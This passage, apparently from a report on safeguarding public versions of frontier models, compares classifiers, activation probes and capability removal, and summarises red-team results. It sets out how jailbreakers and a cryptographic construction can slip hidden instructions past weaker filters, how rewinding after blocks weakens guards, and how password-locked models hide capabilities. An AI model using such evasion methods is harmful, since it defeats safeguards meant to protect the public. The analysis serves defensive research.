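To close both gaps, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Used alone, it took 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now had to check every answer. They reduced the compute by running two classifiers in sequence. The first used little compute, screened everything, and passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second classifier. Many false alarms from the first were acceptable because a flag led only to a second check, not a refusal.

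Their final system replaced the cheap classifier with an activation probe. While a model writes, it computes internal states, called activations, which it would otherwise discard. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns in training. In one of the paper's examples, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

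The probe is harder to train than its formula implies, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token, and a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. The researchers averaged the probe's score z over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not trigger it. They then weighted each position's training error in proportion to exp(z), so a passage that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. A low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore adds very little to the training error, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange is weighted heavily and strongly corrected.

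On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the probe let through around 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as a classifier made from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless science questions more often. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two text classifiers. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. The decision then depends on a combined score, weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

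### How strong the evidence for classifiers is

The researchers tested each design by paying people to find jailbreaks that would work across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail it would give without safeguards.

| Design | Computation (old pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
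|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The first row describes a newer build of the 2025 design, which is why its refusal rate is well below the original 0.38%. The final system ran on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, scoring requests without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, and some of those requests may have been harmful, so it would have wrongly refused at most 0.05%. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to computation.

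The savings in computation are much better established than the gain in robustness, because the testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. If the old pair and the final system were equally easy to break, chance alone would leave the final system with one or none of the 14 jailbreaks about 15% of the time, given how many queries each received. The comparison between the old pair and the exchange classifier is weaker still, because the corresponding figure is about 25%. The researchers also changed the target questions and the bounty payments between rounds, and the designs guarded different Claude models.

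Another measure of robustness is how long a jailbreak takes to find. Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the old pair got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours of work. Red-teamers found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found none against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

Some may still exist. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence either, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that tests only with bounty hunters may therefore overestimate how well its guard would stop a well-equipped attacker.

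Even so, the evidence favours classifiers over refusal training as the main barrier to jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding from the 2025 work that the system's robustness depends largely on the classifiers rather than the model they guard. The fall from 86% to 4.4% is also far too large to be due to chance. But these figures come from Anthropic, which designed, tested and sells the systems.

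### Fable 5's two stages

Fable 5 uses the same design for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic, a language-model classifier examines what the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether to block the exchange. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges, with variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and then added attacks from automated red-teaming. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out on its own, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

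For a two-stage guard, the share of harmful requests caught is a product:

share caught = share that the probe escalates × share of those that the system blocks

If the probe escalates 99% of harmful requests and the second stage blocks 98% of those, the system catches about 97% overall. A better second classifier could block more of the requests it receives, but it could not catch the 1% that the probe misses. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, which means it also escalates a lot of harmless traffic. On Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges that reached it. Anthropic says that on Fable 5.1 the probe escalates everything it flags as related to cybersecurity, harmful or not.

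The classifiers sort cyber requests into four categories. Anthropic prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or moving stolen data. "High-risk dual use" includes exploit development and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Secure coding, log analysis and similar work count as benign.

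Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two categories completely. They also block a large part of the low-risk category as a safety margin. Any block on benign work is a mistake. High-risk dual use is the hardest category for any guard that works from the conversation alone, because an attacker can claim to have permission. Anthropic expects to keep blocking such work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

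The wide coverage leads to more flags on harmless requests. The system on Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of queries, while Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in just under 5% of sessions. The two figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many queries, but the earlier system covered only a narrow set of weapons questions, while Fable 5's covers most of biology and much of security work. When Anthropic added a classifier after the June suspension, it acknowledged that the classifier flagged even more harmless coding and debugging. By September, Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

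For biology, Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with a very broad classifier first and then, with advice from outside experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to add detailed exceptions for harmless uses. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months. Refusal training would be harder to correct, because every change would mean retraining and retesting the main model.

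### What a fallback model changes

Fable 5 could afford so many false alarms partly because a blocked request usually still gets an answer. A guard's cost has two parts:

cost = (harmless requests flagged × cost of each false alarm) + (harmful requests missed × harm of each miss)

A fallback model makes each false alarm less inconvenient for the user. Suppose a slightly worse answer from a weaker model inconveniences a harmless user a quarter as much as an outright refusal. The developer can then flag four times as many harmless requests for the same total inconvenience, which allows a stricter threshold that misses fewer harmful requests.

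But the fallback doesn't affect harmful requests that the classifiers still miss. Fable 5 answers those with the full ability of Mythos 5, limited only by its refusal training. Anthropic's claim that a fallback answer is "a far better experience" than a refusal is about harmless users, not security. If a developer adds a fallback but keeps its old classifier threshold, its customers will be happier but the same amount of capability will leak.

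The fallback model also has to be weak enough on the blocked subjects. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, it kept Opus 4.8 as the cybersecurity fallback, even though the stronger Claude Opus 5 was already on general release. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 5 produced a full working exploit in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8 in the earlier run. A stronger fallback would serve harmless users better, but its own safeguards would have to prevent misuse of a much more capable model.

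### What a weaker filter cannot catch

Running a classifier costs money, so developers make it from a smaller model than the one it guards. Ball and colleagues used cryptography to study whether a cheap filter of this kind can always work. In their setting, the filter's designer can send prompts to the model and see its answers, but the filter cannot read the model's weights or internal state. The filter must let through nearly all prompts from a harmless source that is varied enough to produce many different prompts.

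Their main theorem is that, for any such source, some model can be given harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction inside an innocent-looking text. Writing any text involves many arbitrary choices, such as which of two equally good words to use, and the attacker makes those choices spell out an encrypted version of the instruction. Because encrypted messages look random, the text looks like any other from the same source. The model reads the encrypted message from the choices, decrypts it and obeys it.

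To keep the filter from doing the same, the attacker locks the key in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of computation to open. The puzzle multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get a number n, picks a starting number r, and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who doesn't know p and q has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times in a row. More computers do not help, because each step needs the result of the last. The attacker knows p and q and can take a shortcut, first reducing the exponent to e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then computing r^e mod n.

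With p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5, the number n is 33. Repeated squaring modulo 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The shortcut takes e as the remainder of 32 divided by 20, which is 12, and 2^12 = 4,096 is also 4 modulo 33. The shortcut saves no work with numbers this small. But if t is a billion and n has about 600 digits, the attacker needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs a billion. The model can do a billion multiplications, but a filter with much less compute cannot.

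Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters stronger than the model. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key that anyone can use, even a stronger filter will fail as long as it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They also show that checking outputs can fail if nothing in the text reveals that it is harmful, and that letting the filter rewrite prompts instead of only rejecting them does not always help. The proof for rewriting relies on watermarks, which are hidden marks in a text that survive editing.

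These results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved. The squaring puzzle fails if someone can factor n quickly, which a large enough quantum computer could do. Cryptographers have since built time-lock puzzles on a different problem, learning with errors, that may withstand quantum computers. The shared-key result needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These cannot exist if P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nobody knows whether P equals NP. Faster algorithms that still take more than polynomial time would not break the assumptions, though attackers would have to use larger numbers. Even without these assumptions, an attacker and a model that share a random key as long as the message can hide a single harmful prompt from any filter, however powerful.

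The bigger limitation is that Ball and colleagues built the model in their proof to look for hidden messages and obey them, behaviour they accept is contrived. They show that some models defeat every weaker filter, but not that Fable 5 is one of them. The practical concern is that a capable model will often decode a disguised request if the user asks it to, while a smaller classifier may be unable to decode it. The attacks on Anthropic's first classifiers exploited a simple form of this gap.

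Fable 5's guard also falls partly outside the theorem. The probe reads the model's internal state, so if the model decodes a hidden request, the probe might detect the result without doing the decoding itself. It isn't guaranteed to, because it is only a simple weighted sum. The classifier reads the answer as well as the prompt, so the attacker would have to disguise both. A wide safety margin helps less, because the attacker could hide the instruction in a prompt about cookery.

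Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. For a developer shipping two versions, their theorem supports a narrower conclusion, that no amount of testing can show that a text filter that uses little compute catches all harmful text. The theorem gives no estimate of how often attackers will succeed, how much work they will need or how much capability a disguised request will recover.

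### The guards under five conditions

Developers measure jailbreaks and false alarms most, but customer fine-tuning, theft and the need to serve different customers differently can matter as much to a developer that ships two versions.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can weaken its trained refusals. A text classifier is a separate program, so fine-tuning the model doesn't change it, but the tuned model might answer in a style that was absent from the classifier's training data. A probe has a similar problem, because fine-tuning can shift the internal states it was trained on. A developer that sells fine-tuning for a guarded model would need to retest its classifiers and probes on the tuned versions.

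Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any guard that sits outside them. A thief with Fable 5's weights would only need to remove the refusal training to have Mythos 5. Anthropic judged at launch that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think that such attackers were giving this priority. To protect against theft as well, a developer would have to release a public version that lacks the capability altogether.

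Classifiers have the clearest advantage over trained refusal when customers need different levels of access. Anthropic's safeguards plan for an earlier generation of models already let some users use models without classifier restrictions on their output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two access programmes for the current pair, one for life scientists and one for cybersecurity teams. With refusal training, a developer that wanted to open each field separately would need either different weights for each combination of open fields or a model whose refusals varied reliably by account.

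If a developer wants to release one model in two versions, the evidence favours guarding the disputed fields with classifiers and a probe, and keeping refusal training for requests that no customer should make. The model would then still refuse those requests from vetted users, and a thief would have to remove only the refusal training.

| Condition | Refusal training | Classifier that reads text | Activation probe |
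|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | Weak alone: 86% succeeded in Anthropic's 2025 tests | Much stronger: 4.4% succeeded once Anthropic added its first classifiers | Close to a small text classifier, and stronger when combined with one |
| Customer fine-tuning | Can weaken it, even with harmless data | Leaves it intact, but it may misjudge the tuned model's answers | Leaves it intact, but may shift the states it reads |
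| Stolen weights | Stays in the weights until the thief trains it away | Gone: the thief need not run it | Gone: the thief need not run it |
| False alarms | Correcting them means retraining the model | The developer can move the threshold, and a fallback model can answer | More frequent on harmless science, so it works best as a first screen |
| Switching per customer | Needs a second set of weights or a boundary that varies by account | The developer can switch it off by field and customer | The developer can switch it off by field and customer |

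## Making the public version lack the capability

A developer could give the public a model that lacks a dangerous capability instead of one that has it behind safeguards. Jailbreakers and thieves would then have little to unlock. But a model that lacks the capability can give the same test answers as one that has it but doesn't show it, so the developer needs another way to tell them apart.

### Hidden and absent capabilities

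*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models deliberately built with hidden abilities. It defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it does the task well, and as possessing the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that supplies the capability, such as one containing a whole French–English dictionary in a translation test, doesn't count. A capability the model possesses is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

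To make a password-locked model, the researchers trained a strong model on examples that paired prompts containing a password with strong answers, and all other prompts with a much weaker model's answers. In the coding test, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. A tester without the password would have concluded that the larger model was bad at programming.

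The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers without the password. On tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that had been locked with a different password. Even without good answers to train on, the researchers could often recover the ability by rewarding the model's better attempts.

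These models are old, and an attacker needs either the model's weights or permission to fine-tune it. But GPT-6 Astra's refusal boundary has a similar design, with the user's account in place of the password. The experiment shows that poor answers in ordinary tests are weak evidence that a capability is gone, though it can't show how easily someone could unlock Astra. A better test is to measure how much training restores the capability, and to compare that with the amount needed by a model that was never trained on the material.

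### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a capability out of a model is to remove the relevant text before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology related to weapons, training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A keyword search found documents with at least two suspect terms, and a small language model then selected which of them to remove. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A stricter version removed every document the keyword search found, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training.

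The researchers tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless topics close to dangerous ones. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they did not score measurably lower on general tests.

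O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. The attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so a serious attacker could get enough computing power but might struggle to get good training material. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

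The evidence from Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, is less clear. Its developers left some viral genomes out of its training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Black and colleagues (2025) improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

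Newer methods remove less harmless text or make relearning harder. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens gives a better trade-off than removing whole documents. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text and periodically trained the model to predict such text badly. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone.

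However, filtering produces only the public version. A developer that also wants an unguarded version has to train it separately, and then train another version for each additional field it opens.

### Unlearning and distillation

A developer can also train a finished model to do badly on the dangerous material, which researchers call unlearning. The result usually resembles a password-locked model, because fine-tuning soon restores the ability.

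In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can behave as if it lacks a capability while its weights still contain it. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

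This suggests a way to make unlearning last. The developer first suppresses the ability in the existing model, then distills that model into a fresh one. The fresh model copies the useful behavior but never receives the weights in which the ability was hidden. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy instead of a blank one:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

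The copy is undamaged when α is 0 and starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. More damage made relearning slower but took more computation to repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

They also tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters, using WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. The method slowed relearning in both fields.

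A developer shipping a pair could give vetted users the original model and the public the distilled one. It could also test the finished model before deciding what to remove, whereas filtering requires that decision before training. But the developer would again have to maintain two sets of weights.

### Removable weights

Another approach trains both versions together and confines the dangerous knowledge to weights that the developer can delete. At each training step, the software computes gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the model's prediction error. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced masks on these gradients that let each piece of training text change only chosen parts of the model.

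Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology and handled the text in three ways:

1. For articles labelled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
2. For some articles labelled as other subjects, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
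3. The remaining text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The remaining model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. Relearning also took 92 million tokens after strict filtering.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was only as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights once they had started to specialise in Spanish.

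But good isolation can leave the unguarded version weak. Shilov and colleagues measured how much computation a normal model would need to predict biology text as well as the unguarded version does. The table shows this amount as a share of the normal model's full training computation.

| Setting | Biology with reserved weights | Biology after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Strict isolation | 15% | 1% |
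| Looser isolation | 70% | 12% |

Under strict isolation, vetted biologists would get a model that is poor at biology. The looser setting gives them a much better model but leaves more biology in the public version. For comparison, filtering left the equivalent of 4–5%.

### Several versions from one training run

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several fields at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted field to each layer of the model:

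layer output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core always runs. Text from a restricted field always trains that field's module and, with a set probability, the core as well. A higher probability makes the model better at the field but leaves more of the knowledge in the core. General text trains the core, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the core works with or without one.

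The researchers used four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. These modules have 16 possible combinations, and training a separate filtered model for each of just five combinations would take five times the computation of one GRAM run.

A developer could use such a model to serve the public and vetted users as follows:

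1. It labels as much of the training text as it can by field and trains the model once.
2. It tests the model with each module on and off, and tries to restore the missing abilities by fine-tuning.
3. It serves the public with the restricted modules off, preferably from machines that do not hold them.
4. It switches on the virology module for a verified virologist and the cybersecurity module for a verified security team.

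This would match Anthropic's practice of lifting safeguards field by field, except that a jailbreak of the public version couldn't switch on a module that version lacked. If the developer kept all the modules on every server, a theft or a mistake in an account setting could still expose them.

Roland and colleagues found that GRAM stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and did better than filtering when only half the text was labelled. In that case, a GRAM model with its modules off predicted text from the restricted fields only as well as a normal model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model matched a normal model 85% of the way through.

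The researchers suggest that 60% remains because, in small models, most of the improvement on any subject comes from learning language in general, which the core is supposed to keep. The gap widened in larger models, as specialised knowledge began to matter more. But a developer cannot determine from prediction scores alone whether what remains includes anything dangerous.

A simpler method did about as well when all the text had labels. The researchers trained a model on general text only, froze it, and added a small set of weights for each restricted field. The public would get the base model, and vetted users would also get the additions. But turning on several additions at once generally made this model worse, which didn't happen with GRAM. The restricted fields also made up only 1% of the training text, and the additions might be too small to learn a larger field well.

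Developers can also add private modules to an existing model. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with downloadable weights, in which researchers froze the original weights and trained only the new modules. The modules never ran for users without permission, and switching access off and on again restored the same behavior. But this protects only what the modules add, so any dangerous ability in the original weights remains available to everyone.

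### The cost in general ability

The methods differ in how many versions they produce and in what the public version loses.

| Method | Largest model tested | Versions from one training run | Measured loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | one | none found on general tests |
| Unlearning and distillation (Lee and colleagues) | 2 billion | one, plus another by distillation | 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad academic test |
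| Reserved weights, strict (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | two | equivalent to 5% less training on general topics |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | 16 with four modules | equivalent to 1–4% less training on general text, in models of 200 and 400 million |

Lee and colleagues attribute much of their loss to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training did. A developer could distill on more text.

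The model loses far more ability in subjects close to the forbidden one. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing biology with strictly isolated weights set the model back by the equivalent of 38% of its training on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Filtering out only biology articles set it back by 7%, and filtering out the related subjects as well set it back by 67%. A public model that lacked biology might therefore be noticeably worse for a medical student. This is harder to correct than an overcautious classifier, though with modules, Roland and colleagues could restore an ability gradually by raising m from 0 to 1.

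All these models are far smaller than the ones developers now ship in pairs. Filtering and GRAM both removed more capability as models grew, but Shilov and colleagues warn that frontier models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Biology and hacking

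Removal should work best for knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why filtering worked for their biology questions but did not reliably prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests in other researchers' experiments. Facts about a particular virus fit this description better than hacking does, because hacking draws on the same ability to read code, find bugs and write programs that a useful coding model needs.

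None of these experiments tests that difference directly. Lee and colleagues slowed the relearning of cybersecurity as well as biology, but measured it with multiple-choice questions. GRAM's cybersecurity text was academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while ordinary code in every language except Lisp went to the core. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could write an exploit. They acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

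The closest evidence from a commercial model is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. The company's announcement, reposted as *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, describes experiments during training to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Coding improved markedly over Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, but the commentator Zvi writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that cyber ability stayed about the same.

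This suggests that a developer can somewhat limit a model's hacking ability while its coding improves. But without a normally trained version of Opus 4.7 for comparison, nobody can tell how much the effort contributed. The model also still had roughly its predecessor's cyber skill, and Anthropic still added safeguards that block high-risk requests.

Biological capability may also be harder to isolate than the question sets imply. Anthropic's models are skilled with gene-therapy viruses, though Anthropic did not train them for this. If such a skill comes partly from general reasoning and ordinary biology, removing documents about dangerous pathogens would not remove all of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a related weakness in its own method: the classifier identifies text about a subject rather than the text that makes a model more capable.

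### Missing knowledge in the prompt

A model that lacks dangerous facts can still use them if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for non-experts to answer without the abstracts, but both the filtered models and the unfiltered one performed well when the prompt included the right abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect removable weights to have the same weakness.

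O'Brien and colleagues reduced the problem with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. Models trained this way resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

These questions tested little more than whether the model could repeat a paper's contents, which may be of little help to an attacker who already has the right paper. A stronger model might combine many papers, spot errors in a plan or adapt a method to new conditions, so a result from a 6.9-billion-parameter model probably understates the problem. The public version may also find the papers itself if it can search the web. A developer would then again need a classifier, to screen search results and uploaded documents.

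A developer could also use the same weakness to build the two versions. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping dual-use knowledge in a database that the model can consult only for trusted users. Everyone would use the same filtered weights, but when a vetted biologist asked a question, the model would also receive the missing facts. The database could supply facts about a pathogen, but probably not the practised skill of turning a software flaw into a working exploit.

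## Testing the classifiers and the fallback before release

In current pairs, the public version usually still has the dangerous capability, so the developer needs to test before release whether outsiders can make it act like the unguarded version. Anthropic has published detailed results of such tests for the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### A test in eight steps

The first five steps follow Anthropic's practice with Fable 5. The last three would show more about how much capability a jailbreak gives away.

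1. Choose tasks that the fallback model can usually complete with its safeguards off. If a tester fails, the likely reason is then the guard and not a lack of skill in the model.
2. Run the tasks without any disguise, to check that the classifiers cover them at all.
3. Fix each tester's access, time and budget in advance. This includes whether testers can automate their requests and whether they can return to an earlier point after a block.
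4. Record the hours, attempts and expertise that each success took.
5. Try each successful jailbreak on the other tasks, to find out whether it is task-specific or universal.
6. Sort the failures into requests that a classifier blocked, requests that the model refused, and requests that got through but produced poor work. The last kind means that the guard has a hole, even if the tester gained nothing from it.
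7. Repeat the successful jailbreaks on hard tasks where the unguarded version is far ahead, and calculate the recovered share.
8. Switch the fallback on, run the attacks again and note which model wrote each answer.

Anthropic's tasks included exploiting software flaws, writing ransomware and worms, and breaking into a target system. They ranged in length from a few actions to a long session.

The fifth step matters because an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak across tasks. If finding a jailbreak takes 40 hours, an attacker with ten different tasks needs 400 hours with task-specific jailbreaks but only 40 with a universal one.

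A developer also needs a standard for passing. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. In its launch post, Anthropic explains that it wanted any remaining jailbreak to be slow and costly enough for the company to detect and stop it before anyone used it at scale. This standard does not define a break, which could be one harmful answer or a complete attack.

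### The tests of Fable 5

Anthropic attacked the safeguards itself, hired outside firms to test them, and ran two bounties with Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming contests. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute the launch version of the safeguards. Many of the testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with very similar safeguards, as a stand-in for Fable 5.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | What they obtained |
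|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | a few hours, then about two days | single answers, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bounty | stand-in | about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | nothing |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns in each run | 5% of the tasks |
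| Trajectory Labs | stand-in | five days adapting one attack, about five more on another | a Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | not stated | about 20 hours | nothing |
| ALICE | stand-in | not stated | none of the tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | nothing |

The UK institute got furthest against Fable 5's own safeguards. Its red-teamers combined manual and automated methods, and within hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several harmful steps in a row while using tools. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, but they were still improving the attack when Fable 5 launched. The institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because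 it had little time for testing and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

The unnamed partner also tried single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The partner's result probably differed from the institute's because the partner used public jailbreaks, which a developer can collect and train against, while the institute developed a new one. A test that uses only public jailbreaks mostly measures whether the developer has kept up with known jailbreaks.

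Whether Fable 5 met Anthropic's standard depends on whether a break means one harmful answer or a complete long attack. Testing produced a harmful answer within hours, but no complete long attack in two to three days. Defining a break as a complete attack fits the capability gap better, since Mythos 5 is furthest ahead of public models at finishing an exploit. But the institute did not measure how much the single harmful answers would help an attacker.

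Participants in the bounties worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where they could write their own standing instructions and use other models, as long as the model under test did the key intellectual work. Both successful jailbreaks in the public bounty were for simpler tasks that defenders might also do, and each needed changes specific to its task. The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested.

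Anthropic's launch post cites more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing that found no universal jailbreak, but nearly all of that testing seems to have been done on the stand-in. Public participants made about 100 attempts an hour. At that rate, the 2,000 private submissions against Fable 5 itself would have taken about 20 hours.

The private bounty was also too small to show whether Fable 5 is as hard to break as the stand-in. Participants broke the stand-in about once in every 50,000 attempts. If Fable 5 were ten times easier to break, 2,000 submissions would still produce no successes about two-thirds of the time.

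Anthropic's automated attacker allows a more direct comparison, because it attempted the same tasks on several models. The attacker was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, and it could start again or go back whenever it was blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. It would probably have completed at least 73% on an unguarded Fable 5, which is more capable than Opus 4.7. If so, the guard prevented at least 93% of the attacker's would-be successes.

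The tasks were mostly simple, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. The 5% figure could also be too low for a determined attacker using different methods, because Anthropic had trained the classifiers partly on its own automated attacks.

### The Firefox exploit

Trajectory Labs got the most serious result on the stand-in. Its testers used Opus 4.8 behind Fable 5's safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox. They had developed the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. The firm's other jailbreaks worked only on individual, simpler tasks. It spent about five more days on a published attack method, which produced some single answers and limited progress on longer tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

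In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet seen successful jailbreaks on its production system for more complex and realistic tasks. This is consistent with the Firefox result only because Trajectory Labs attacked the stand-in, not the production system. The post does not mention that the firm had produced a browser exploit behind nearly the same guard.

The stand-in differs from Fable 5 in two ways. Its activation probe was trained on the same data as Fable 5's but reads a different model's internal state, so the two probes may miss different attacks. Opus 4.8 is also the weaker model, and disguising a request can make a model perform worse. Opus 4.8 might therefore fail at a disguised task that gets past the guard, even if Fable 5 could complete it. A developer that tests on a stand-in should look especially closely at attacks that got past the guard but produced poor work.

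### Why rewinding matters

Bounty participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not rewind a conversation after a block. Identity checks and a short schedule further limited the number of attempts on Fable 5.

The ban on rewinding can make a guard look far stronger than it is. Suppose a task has k steps and the attacker gets each one past the guard with probability p. On average, the attacker needs:

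without rewinding: 1 / pᵏ attempts at the whole task

with rewinding: k / p attempts at single steps

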